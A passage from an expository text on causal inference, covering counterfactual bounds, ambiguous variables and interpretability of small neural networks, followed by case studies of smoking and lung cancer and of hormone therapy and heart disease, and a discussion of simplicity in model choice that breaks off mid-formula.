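In general, if the recovery rates are p with the drug and q without it, the share of people helped is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. For the drug with two recovery rates of 50%, that share could be anything from 0% to 50%.

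This uncertainty matters in civil cases, where, Pearl notes, a defendant is responsible for an injury if the defendant's action was more likely than not necessary for it to occur. Suppose that 70% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 40% of others, and that exposure was random. The probability that an exposed person who fell ill would have stayed well without exposure is between 30/70 (43%) and 60/70 (86%), so even a perfect experiment would not show whether it is above one half.

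Records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the range. In the example with the resistant patients, a trial would show that 25% survive if everyone takes the drug. Doctors' records would show that 21.5% of all patients took it and survived. The other 3.5% must be patients who did not take it but would have survived with it. The records would also show that 48.3% of all patients did not take the drug and died, so it could have saved at most 3.5/48.3 of them, or about 7%. The true figure of 2% is within this limit, but the trial and the records cannot determine it.

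### Assuming that nobody is harmed

If k is zero, h is exactly 30%. This assumption is called *monotonicity*, and Wu and Wang (2026) describe it in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* as one of several that go beyond what randomisation provides. If each patient's outcome with the drug were instead statistically independent of their outcome without it, the share helped would be 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, and 12% would be harmed.

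A trial can refute monotonicity, the assumption that the drug harms no one. Suppose that half of the patients are men, and that 90% of the men recover with the drug and 20% without it, while 50% of the women recover with it and 60% without it. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%, but the drug must harm at least 10% of the women, or 5% of all patients. Calculating the limits for each sex and averaging them shows that the drug helps between 35% and 60% of patients.

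But even if no such group turns up, some patients may still be harmed, because they may be scattered across every group that researchers compared. Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. Any assumption that would generally let researchers infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is statistically unverifiable, even if they know the order in which the variables occur.

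Support for monotonicity therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly from knowledge of how a treatment works. It is hard to see how vitamin C could prevent somebody from recovering from scurvy, but the assumption is much riskier for a drug with serious side effects. For recurring conditions such as headaches, doctors can also give the same person a drug on some occasions and not others, but they then have to assume that one headache is like the next and that earlier doses have worn off.

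A weaker assumption, which may be easier to defend, is that patients who would recover without the drug are also more likely than others to recover with it, perhaps because they are healthier to begin with. The share helped is then between 30% and 42%. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) shows that some much stronger sets of assumptions about causal mechanisms fix the answer to every counterfactual question. One set requires each variable to change in a constant direction as its own hidden causes increase. This would mean that, other things being equal, the patient with the tenth-highest blood pressure on the drug would also have had the tenth-highest without it, and few doctors could be confident of that.

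Averages are enough for some purposes, as Wu and Wang note. A health service that has to give the drug to everyone or to nobody can expect 30 more recoveries per hundred patients if it gives the drug, whether the drug harms none of them or 30. The service needs to know how many patients the drug harms if it considers harming patients worse than leaving them ill, or if it could find out in advance whom the drug would harm.

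### When a variable has no single effect

These calculations also assume that everyone who takes the drug gets the same treatment. This assumption fails when a variable combines things that act differently. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which they treat as a combination of HDL, which helps to prevent heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Their numbers are invented:

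| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Raising total cholesterol from low to medium cuts the risk from 40% to 10% if the increase is in HDL, but raises it to 80% if the increase is in LDL. Medium total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on the heart.

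A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If researchers used a diet that raised HDL, they would find that medium cholesterol protects the heart, but their results would not show that another diet would have the opposite effect. A second team using a different diet could then contradict them, even though both teams had measured their own diet's effect correctly. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that this may be one reason some experiments fail to replicate.

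A combined variable can still have a single effect. In their second example, the risk of heart disease is 10% at low total cholesterol, 30% at medium and 80% at high, whatever the mixture of HDL and LDL. But if HDL also causes some other disease, the effect of total cholesterol on that disease still depends on the mixture. This fits Dong's proposal in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it.

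Data can sometimes show that a variable is badly defined. In the first example, people with the disease that HDL causes are more likely to have high HDL, so among people with medium total cholesterol, they have less heart disease than others. In the second example, this difference disappears because only total cholesterol matters for the heart. Researchers who had never heard of HDL could notice the difference if they happened to measure the other disease. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, propose a more general way to detect badly defined variables, using independent component analysis, which also helps researchers find causal directions from noise.

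The faithfulness assumption rules out coincidences like the one in the second example, where two different mixtures carry exactly the same risk of 30%. A researcher who applied it strictly would conclude that no combined variable of this sort ever has a single effect. Spirtes and Scheines therefore relax the assumption to allow for such cases.

Researchers can also construct variables from detailed measurements. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*, grouped sea temperature patterns in the equatorial Pacific by their relation to wind patterns. Two of the groups were El Niño and La Niña, the region's unusually warm and cool states, although the method used no information about when these had occurred. Grouping the temperatures without regard to the wind did not produce El Niño. This is a promising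 way to choose variables, but the data were observational, so whether each group has a single effect remains open.

### One system, two sets of variables

Total cholesterol discards information about the mixture. Even when no information is lost, there may be more than one way to choose the variables. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, described a causal system that two sets of variables represent equally well, each translatable into the other. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended this to linear models in general. His title refers to Goodman's "grue", which also raised the question of which terms to start with.

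An invented example shows how this works. A boy copies his older sister's gaming, so that his weekly hours B equal her hours S plus a random amount E, which is independent of S and may be negative:

B = S + E.

The graph is S → B. But a researcher could instead record the difference between the children, D = B − S, and their total, T = B + S. Then

D = E and T = D + 2S.

Since D is independent of S, the equation T = D + 2S has the form of a causal model in which D affects T (D → T) and 2S is the noise. D and T determine the original variables, because S = (T − D)/2 and B = (T + D)/2. Someone who started with D and T could find causal claims about S and B artificial, just as it seems artificial to say that the difference causes the total.

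Interventions do not settle which variables are the real ones, because an intervention that looks proper in terms of one pair can look improper in terms of the other. If the parents limit the sister to three hours, her brother's hours will change too, which suggests that S and B are the real variables. But in terms of D and T, this limit sets the total to 6 + D, which depends on the difference, so it looks like an improper intervention on T. The parents could also limit the total to eight hours and let the children keep their usual difference, which changes T and leaves D unchanged. In terms of S and B, this sets the sister's hours to (8 − E)/2, which depends on the noise in her brother's hours, so it is not a proper intervention on S.

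*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that an intervention must leave other things unchanged, such as how the outcome depends on the treatment. But which things an action leaves unchanged depends on the choice of variables, so researchers who use interventions to choose the variables risk assuming the choice they are trying to justify. They can reasonably prefer variables they can set, but this preference reflects their own abilities as well as the system they are studying.

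Checking whether the system settles into a steady state does not distinguish the two descriptions either. Some combinations of effects would make the system grow without limit, but in Eberhardt's linear models, if one description guarantees that the system settles, so does the other.

Simplicity does no better in the example, since each graph has one arrow. The researcher could remove that arrow by recording S and D, which don't affect each other. Any linear model without loops or hidden common causes can be described without arrows by using its noise terms as the variables. A strict preference for fewer arrows would therefore always lead to a description in which no variable affects another, which is useless to a parent who wants to know how limiting the sister would affect her brother.

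The two descriptions agree about what every action would do, so they are more like one theory in two wordings than two rival theories, and the parents can safely use either. But whether "S causes B" is true then depends on the choice of variables, and neither observation nor experiment has shown that there is one correct choice.

### A network in which every part can be inspected

Some of these obstacles disappear in a small artificial neural network, a program of simple units linked by connections that are adjusted during training. Researchers can inspect every unit, set it to any value and rerun the network on the same input, which they can't do with a patient. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this level of access is enough to identify a single explanation of what a network does.

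In one study, researchers trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, where the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right outputs by themselves, and then worked out which logical step each unit in a circuit might perform. In one XOR network they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for places in the network whose states matched its steps. This produced 159 perfect matches.

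Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's usual standards do not guarantee a unique explanation. They leave open whether this matters. A unique explanation may not be needed just to predict or control a network, but understanding it may require stricter standards.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a partial answer. Suppose that two units in a network, A and B, each copy the input, and that the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit alone explains the network's normal behaviour, and the two explanations are the same size, so a preference for smaller explanations can't decide between them. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output is 1, whereas the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation with only A, which leaves the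 explanation that includes both units.

This is a good reply to the count of 85 circuits, which only had to reproduce the network's normal outputs. It is less effective against the 159 matches, which already required a causal correspondence between the algorithm and the network. Researchers also disagree about how much the surviving explanations conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes different circuits in larger language models as interchangeable versions of one mechanism, but the circuits examined in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. Further experiments can distinguish circuits that respond differently when researchers alter them, but the choice between interchangeable circuits may be only a choice of description, like the choice between the pair S and B and the pair D and T.

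## How two medical disputes were decided: smoking and hormone therapy

R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had made randomisation a standard part of experiments, thought the existing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer fell well short of proof. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he said the question would be settled by a trial that ordered a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbade another thousand to smoke at all. Nobody could run that trial, so researchers had to eliminate the other explanations one at a time. Forty years later, many doctors believed on similar evidence that hormone therapy protected women's hearts. Researchers were able to test that belief in a trial, and the results contradicted it.

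### The first studies of smoking

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the increase but probably not all of it. Five studies linking the disease to smoking appeared within nine months in 1950 (Thun, 2005, *When truth is unwelcome*).

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with other patients of the same sex and similar age. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, two had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. Among the smokers, 26% of the men with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other men.

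Perhaps the interviewers had exaggerated the smoking of patients they knew to have lung cancer. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had the disease. If the interviewers were biased, they should have recorded these patients as heavy smokers too. But the patients' recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

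Doll and Hill then considered whether lung cancer might cause smoking, or whether something else might cause both. They rejected the first because patients had always taken up smoking before their symptoms began. They rejected the second because they could not "envisage any common cause" that would lead to the habit and then, 20 to 50 years later, to the disease. The second argument was much weaker than the first because it relied on what the two of them could think of.

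Critics also objected that these studies began with sick people and asked about their past. Later studies recorded people's smoking habits first and then tracked deaths. Burney (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, summarised three of them for the US Public Health Service. Among about 40,000 British doctors, the annual death rate from lung cancer per 100,000 men was 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Among 187,783 American men, it was 12.8 for those who had never smoked and 127.2 for those who smoked only cigarettes. A study of 249,000 holders of US government life insurance also found a ratio of about ten to one.

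### Fisher's two rivals

Fisher accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated. He complained that the many later studies merely repeated the same kind of evidence, and he proposed two other explanations:

- A genotype causes both: smoking ← genotype → lung cancer
- Early disease leads people to smoke: smoking ← early disease → lung cancer

Fisher's second explanation was that early lung cancer might lead people to smoke. The cancer develops for years before anyone notices it, and he suggested that slight inflammation in this period might make people reach for a cigarette, as they do after a small disappointment. He thought the genotype was the likelier explanation, but he claimed only that both needed investigation.

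Fisher also had some evidence that genes influence smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that the smoking habits of German twins were distinctly different in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of fraternal pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. A few weeks later, in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), Fisher presented British data that included identical twins separated at or soon after birth. Of these pairs, 23 out of 27 had similar habits, about the same proportion as among identical twins who grew up together.

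This was good evidence that genotype influences smoking. Fisher had only an analogy to support the claim that the same genotype also influences lung cancer. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, so he expected groups of people with different genes to differ too. He had not shown that the genes that encourage smoking also cause lung cancer, or how large their effect might be.

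In letters of 1957, which he reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), Fisher dismissed two facts that had impressed other people. Heavy smokers get more lung cancer than light smokers, and people who quit get less than people who continue. Fisher argued that any explanation of the original association would probably explain these facts too. A genotype might make people smoke more, or make it harder for them to quit. This is logically correct, because people who quit have chosen to do so, rather than having the choice made for them.

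Fisher found one result that seemed to count against smoking as the cause. If smoke causes lung cancer, inhaling should be worse than not inhaling, but Doll and Hill had asked about this and found no clear difference. Fisher reanalysed their figures, comparing men who smoked similar amounts, and calculated that about 445 inhalers should have had lung cancer if inhaling made no difference. The actual number was 399. In a later survey of about a million Americans, however, E. Cuyler Hammond found that the risk rose with how deeply people said they inhaled.

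### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

The most thorough reply to Fisher came in 1959 from Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted 2009). They answered some objections with data. The statistician Joseph Berkson, for example, suspected that the studies had recruited unrepresentative people, such as unusually healthy non-smokers. As Zwahlen (2009) explains in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, they replied that such a bias should fade over the years, but the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger. This also counts against Fisher's early-disease explanation, since people whose cancer was already developing when a study began should mostly have died early in it.

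Data could not answer the objection that some unknown factor X causes both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues therefore asked what X would have to be like. Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that X either is or isn't present in a person. Let p be the share of smokers who have X and q the share of non-smokers who have it. The risk of lung cancer is r for people with X and s for people without it, where r is larger than s. Then

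risk among smokers = p·r + (1 − p)·s

risk among non-smokers = q·r + (1 − q)·s.

If X explains why smokers have the higher risk, p must be larger than q. Multiplying the second line by p/q gives

(p/q) × risk among non-smokers = p·r + (p/q − p)·s.

This is at least as large as the risk among smokers, because p/q is greater than 1. Therefore

risk among smokers ÷ risk among non-smokers ≤ p/q.

If smokers have nine times the risk, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference. A factor that 10% of non-smokers have would need to be present in at least 90% of smokers. A factor that 12% of non-smokers have could not explain the ratio, because 108% of smokers would need to have it. Some comparisons of heavy smokers with non-smokers gave a ratio of about 60, which would require a factor at least 60 times as common among the heavy smokers.

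The inequality also applies to early disease, which would be a common cause of smoking and of the later, visible cancer. The early disease would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, including those who started as teenagers, as among non-smokers. Burney mentions a researcher named Brooke who suggested that the disease might begin at that age and encourage a desire to smoke. This suggestion avoids Doll and Hill's objection about timing, but Cornfield's objection about the size of the difference still applies.

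Leppälä (2023) notes in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that textbooks usually pair this inequality with a second one, which James Schlesselman proved in 1978. Under the second one, X must also multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine.

A factor that only just met both conditions would still be too weak. It would produce the full ratio of nine only if it were present in all smokers and no non-smokers, or if nobody without it ever got lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out how the two conditions combine. Let a be how many times as common X is among smokers, and b how many times it multiplies the risk of cancer. Then X can produce a ratio of at most

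ab / (a + b − 1).

When a and b are both 9, this is 81/17, or about 4.8. Smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 9/4.8, or about 1.9. The formula also covers several hidden factors acting together, and factors with more than two levels.

To find out how strong X would have to be if a and b were equal, set both to E and the result to the observed ratio RR:

E² / (2E − 1) = RR, so E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

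*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding 2017) recommends reporting this number, the *E-value*, in every observational study about causes. For a ratio of 9, it is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A hidden factor would have to be 17.5 times as common among smokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer by 17.5. If it were only 12 times as common, it would have to multiply the risk by 33.

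The E-value measures how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain an association away. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that the E-value doesn't show how likely such confounding is. People still have to judge whether a factor of that strength is plausible, given what the study has already adjusted for. The E-value also ignores other errors, such as poor measurement or a badly chosen sample.

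For smoking, this judgement was fairly easy because nobody could name a factor even nine times as common among smokers, apart from things like matches and stained fingers that come from smoking itself. Doll and Hill had only been able to say that they could not think of a common cause, whereas Cornfield's inequality applies to every common cause, including those nobody has thought of. It does not rule one out, but a factor so closely tied to smoking would be hard to overlook.

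### Quitting, twins and genes

Later evidence tested the two explanations more directly. Richard Peto and colleagues (2000) estimated that about 16% of British men who kept smoking would get lung cancer by the age of 75, if nothing else killed them first. The risk was 10% for men who stopped at 60, 6% for those who stopped at 50, and 2% for those who stopped at 30. To explain this pattern by genes, Fisher would have to assume that genes also influence when people stop, and that smokers with a lower genetic risk of lung cancer tend to stop earlier.

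Researchers have also tested quitting in a randomised trial. The Lung Health Study assigned 5,887 American and Canadian smokers either to a programme to help them stop or to ordinary care. After five years, 22% of the first group had stopped for good, compared with 5% of the second. Over about fourteen years, the death rate from all causes was 18% higher in the ordinary-care group. Because random assignment can't depend on genotype, Fisher's explanation does not apply to this difference. The trial was too small to show an effect on lung cancer deaths alone.

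Researchers could test the genotype explanation by comparing twins. *Genetic component of lung cancer* used a registry of 15,924 pairs of American male twins who had served in the Second World War. If genes strongly affected lung cancer, both twins should have died of it more often in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. They did not, even though identical twins were more alike in their smoking, as Fisher had found. The ratio of identical to fraternal pairs on this measure was 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 1.6, so the study could not exclude a modest genetic effect.

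A sharper test compares identical twins of whom only one has smoked. Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017) used records of 115,407 Nordic twins and found that, in these pairs, the twin who had smoked was 5.4 times as likely to get lung cancer as the one who hadn't (confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). Identical twins have the same genotype, so genotype can't explain the difference. In fraternal pairs the ratio was 5.0. If genotype explained much of the association between smoking and lung cancer, the ratio should have been clearly lower in identical pairs.

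Fisher was right that some genes affect both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008, three research groups found such variants near the nicotine receptor genes on chromosome 15. Smokers smoke about one more cigarette a day for each copy they carry, and people with two copies have roughly 80% more lung cancer than people with none. Schlesselman's inequality implies that a factor that multiplies the risk by 1.8 can explain a risk ratio of at most 1.8 between smokers and nonsmokers. Some of the variants' effect on cancer probably also comes from the extra smoking, and that part would support the explanation Fisher doubted, that smoking causes lung cancer.

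Other researchers worked out how smoke causes tumours. In the 1950s, experimenters used cigarette tar to produce skin cancer in laboratory animals, but animals that inhaled smoke did not develop the usual human type of lung cancer. In 1996, Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues showed that a product of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, attaches to DNA at the same places in a tumour-suppressing gene where smokers' lung tumours often have mutations. If a genotype caused smoking and cancer separately, there would be no reason to expect this match.

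### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's coauthor, listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. Zwahlen points out that Cornfield and colleagues had already considered much of what Hill listed. The evidence on smoking and lung cancer at the time was roughly as follows.

| Consideration | Question | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
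| Strength | Is the association large? | Ratios of about 9, and more for heavy smokers |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Yes, across countries and types of study |
| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to one disease? | No, smokers also had more of many others |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes, usually by decades |
| Gradient | Does more exposure mean more disease? | Yes, among the British doctors for example |
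| Plausibility | Does biology make the effect credible? | Tar caused cancer in animals |
| Coherence | Does it fit other facts about the disease? | Men smoked more and had higher rates |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the risk? | The risk fell after quitting, but by choice |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Soot caused cancer in chimney sweeps |

Hill thought that none of these could prove causation and that none was indispensable. He meant them to help people decide whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect. Smoking did not meet the specificity criterion because it was linked to several diseases, and Berkson thought this a serious objection. But smoke contains many chemicals, and the blood carries them to many organs, so it is not surprising that smoking causes several diseases.

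Philosophers still disagree about how much weight the biological evidence deserves. Williamson (2019) argues in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* that establishing that one thing causes another normally requires showing both that the two correlate after allowing for confounders and that some mechanism links them. His example is an international review of mobile phones and cancer. Two large studies had found a correlation among the heaviest users, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and the reviewers did not conclude that phones cause cancer. For smoking, evidence about mechanisms helped because it did not share the weaknesses of surveys.

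Some rival explanations were never refuted. An unknown factor might have been 20 times as common among smokers and have multiplied the risk of cancer by 20. The evidence from identical twins excludes such a factor only if the twins share it, through their genes or for some other reason. It doesn't exclude a factor that affected only the twin who smoked, such as an event in early childhood. Tobacco companies used such gaps for a long time. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* quotes a 2003 statement from British American Tobacco that nobody had scientifically established how smoking might cause lung cancer. But nobody needs to know how a cause works in order to believe in it. Doctors had good reason to blame smoking before they knew the chemistry, because every remaining rival explanation required a factor that nobody had found, even though it would have been very conspicuous.

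### Hormone therapy and the heart

Menopausal hormone therapy replaces oestrogen, usually with a progestogen, to relieve symptoms such as hot flushes. From the 1980s, many doctors also expected it to prevent heart disease, because women rarely have heart attacks before menopause and oestrogen tablets lower "bad" cholesterol and raise "good" cholesterol.

Observational studies seemed to confirm this. The best known was the Nurses' Health Study, which sent questionnaires to American nurses every two years. In 1991 Meir Stampfer and colleagues reported on 48,470 nurses past menopause, followed for up to ten years. After adjustment for age, smoking and other known risks, the rate of serious heart disease among women taking oestrogen was 0.56 times the rate among women who had never taken it. In 2000 an analysis of 70,533 nurses gave a similar ratio of 0.61.

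The first large trial to contradict them included only women who already had heart disease. In 1998 the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study reported 172 heart attacks or deaths from heart disease among women taking hormones and 176 among women taking a placebo, out of 2,763 women in all. Hormones might still have protected women with healthy hearts.

The Women's Health Initiative tested this by randomly assigning 16,608 American women aged 50 to 79, most of them healthy, to combined hormones or a placebo. The researchers planned to continue for about eight and a half years but stopped in 2002 after an average of 5.2 years, mainly because of breast cancer. The ratios below compare the hormone group with the placebo group.

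| Outcome | Ratio | Difference per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from heart disease | 1.29 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 2.13 | 8 more |
| Breast cancer | 1.26 | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 5 fewer |

The final ratio for heart disease was 1.24, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.54. This did not firmly establish that the hormones harm the heart, but it made it very hard to believe that they cut the risk by nearly half in women like the participants. A parallel trial tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The ratio was 0.91, and its difference from 1 could easily be due to chance.

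### Why the studies disagreed

Many epidemiologists thought hormone therapy looked beneficial because the women who took it were healthier to begin with. These women tended to be richer and slimmer, to exercise more and to see their doctors more often. In one American study from the 1980s, they were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide and murder, which oestrogen does not plausibly prevent.

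The E-value shows how vulnerable the earlier finding was. A ratio of 0.56 is equivalent to 1/0.56, or about 1.8, in the other direction, and its E-value is

1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3.0.

Hidden differences of that size are plausible, especially if several act together. The E-value is only 1.8 for a ratio of 0.80, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. But it is harder to explain the whole conflict by hormone users being healthier. Hidden factors would need an E-value of about 4 to turn a true ratio of 1.29 into an apparent 0.56, in a study that compared nurses with other nurses and had already adjusted for the main risks.

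A second explanation is that the two studies began following hormone users at different stages. The trial followed each woman from the day she started treatment. In the nurses' study, most women taking hormones at any given time were long-term users who had already come through the first years safely. If a nurse started hormones and had a heart attack before her next questionnaire, the analysis counted her as a non-user. This would hide an early danger, and in the trial the risk was highest in the first year.

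In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, comparing women who had just started combined hormones with similar women who had not. The ratio for heart disease was now 0.96 over the whole period and 1.42 in the first two years. The confidence intervals were wide and both included 1, but much of the apparent protection had disappeared even though the reanalysis used no new information about the women's health or wealth. So the healthier-user explanation, though probably partly true, was not the main one in this study.

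The third explanation is timing. The nurses typically started hormones around menopause, while two thirds of the women in the trial of combined hormones were 60 or older. Oestrogen might slow damage in healthy arteries but trigger clots in already diseased ones. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined the data from both Women's Health Initiative trials and grouped the women by years since menopause.

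| Years since menopause | Ratio for heart disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 | 0.50 to 1.16 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 | 0.84 to 1.45 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 | 1.03 to 1.58 |

The trend fits the timing explanation, and Hernán and colleagues found a similar trend among the nurses. But the first row is also compatible with no benefit or slight harm. In a smaller trial of 643 women, published in 2016, oestrogen slowed the thickening of the neck arteries in women who started within six years of menopause but not in those who started after ten. Slower thickening may not lead to fewer heart attacks, which the trial did not measure. Settling the matter would take a very large trial, because few women in their fifties have heart attacks.

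### Where hormone therapy stands

By 2026, the evidence still supported a narrower conclusion than many people had drawn in the enthusiasm of the 1990s or the alarm of 2002. Hormones work well against hot flushes, and the serious risks are small for most healthy women who start before 60. After 18 years, about 27% of the women in the two trials had died, in both the hormone and placebo groups. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive medicine, recommended against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease.

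American labels for hormone therapy had carried a boxed warning since 2003. In November 2025 the Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to remove references to heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from it, but to keep the warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. It approved the first revised labels in February 2026. The agency argued that the old warning relied too much on data from older women and kept younger women from a useful treatment.

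That is a reasonable argument about the warning. But the announcement also said that women who start early may reduce their risk of heart disease by as much as half, and this has much weaker support. The closest result in the Women's Health Initiative came from its trial of oestrogen alone. In 2011 Andrea LaCroix and colleagues reported from the extended follow-up that women who had joined in their fifties and were assigned to oestrogen had about 0.59 times the rate of heart disease of those assigned to placebo. But this was one age group in a trial of women who had had a hysterectomy, and the trial of combined hormones found no such reduction at that age. The combined-hormone trial refuted the claim that hormones protect women in general. It did not settle whether they protect women who start early, and the evidence needed to settle that is still missing.

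### Why one verdict held

Hill's considerations alone would not have distinguished the two cases. In the 1990s the evidence for hormone therapy was consistent, the treatment came before the outcome, and its effect on cholesterol provided a plausible mechanism. That mechanism was real, but oestrogen tablets also promote clotting, and the cholesterol results could not show which effect would be greater. A known mechanism is therefore weaker support when a treatment acts in several ways.

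The most obvious difference between the two cases was the size of the association. The E-value, which is the minimum risk ratio a hidden factor would need with both the exposure and the disease to explain away their association, was 17.5 for smoking and lung cancer but 3 for hormones and heart disease. Anyone could have calculated these values, at least roughly, from Cornfield's inequality before the hormone trial.

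The two disputes also differed in the variety of their evidence. Fisher complained that the studies of smoking repeated one another, and his doubts would have deserved more respect if that had remained true. But later researchers looked for cases in which the causal explanation and its rivals predicted different results, such as the risk to identical twins with different smoking habits. The observational studies of hormones mostly used the same design, comparing women who chose treatment with women who did not. Their agreement could show that the association was real, but not whether they all shared an error.

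A small association can still be causal. Non-smokers who live with smokers have only about 1.2 to 1.3 times the usual risk of lung cancer, which gives an E-value below 2. Researchers still accept that other people's smoke causes lung cancer, largely because they already know that the same smoke causes it in smokers. There was no comparable evidence to support the figure of 0.56 for hormone therapy and heart disease.

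## Whether simplicity is a reason to choose

Doctors who blamed smoking for lung cancer preferred that explanation to one that required an unknown factor. Their choice fits *Ockham's razor*, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler theory when other things are equal. The maxim is hard to justify because the truth may be complicated.

Curve fitting is the usual example. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, yet scientists often choose a straight line that misses all the points slightly. In the invented example below, the true relation is y = x, but each measurement is off by 0.2. The last column gives the cubic curve through all four measured points.

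| x | True y | Measured y | Best straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.96 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.88 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | (none) | 3.80 | 1.0 |

The cubic fits perfectly because it fits the errors as well as the pattern, and its prediction for x = 4 is wrong by 3, while the line's is wrong by only 0.2. But this example assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. If y had followed the cubic, the line would have predicted badly. A defence of simplicity has to give a reason that holds for someone who does not know whether the line or the cubic is true.

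### Flexible hypotheses spread their bets

Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, in some particular order. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which gives this sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. The other is that the coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. To find the probability of the sequence on this hypothesis, one averages over all the values of p:

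∫ p⁶(1 − p)⁴ dp = 6! × 4! / 11! = 1/2310.

The evidence therefore favours the fair coin by 2310/1024, or about 2.3 to 1. The second hypothesis allows p = 0.6, which fits the tosses better than p = 0.5 and gives the sequence a probability of about 1/837, but it also allows values such as 0.1 and 0.95, which fit badly and lower the average.

A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible results. With p unknown, every number of heads from 0 to 10 in ten tosses has the same probability, about 9%. A fair coin has a 21% chance of six heads but only a 0.1% chance of ten. If all ten tosses had been heads, the evidence would have favoured the unknown bias by 93 to 1. The probability calculus therefore penalises flexibility without Bayesians having to add a rule in favour of simple hypotheses.

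Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* that such arguments are circular because they assume from the start that simpler possibilities are more probable. In the coin example, a Bayesian who gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2 puts as much probability on the single value 0.5 as on all the other values together. Someone who suspected a trick coin with p close to 0.6 could concentrate the bias hypothesis's probability near that value, and the same ten tosses would then favour bias by about 1.2 to 1.

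This objection seems right, but there is a good reason to single out 0.5 for coins, since people have tossed a great many ordinary coins and found them close to fair. The penalty on flexibility is as reasonable as the priors behind it, and in this case those priors rest on evidence.

### Guarding against noise

A second defence says nothing about which hypothesis is probably true. In the early 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to compare families of hypotheses by how well they are likely to predict new data. In its simplest form, the score is

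ln(L) − k,

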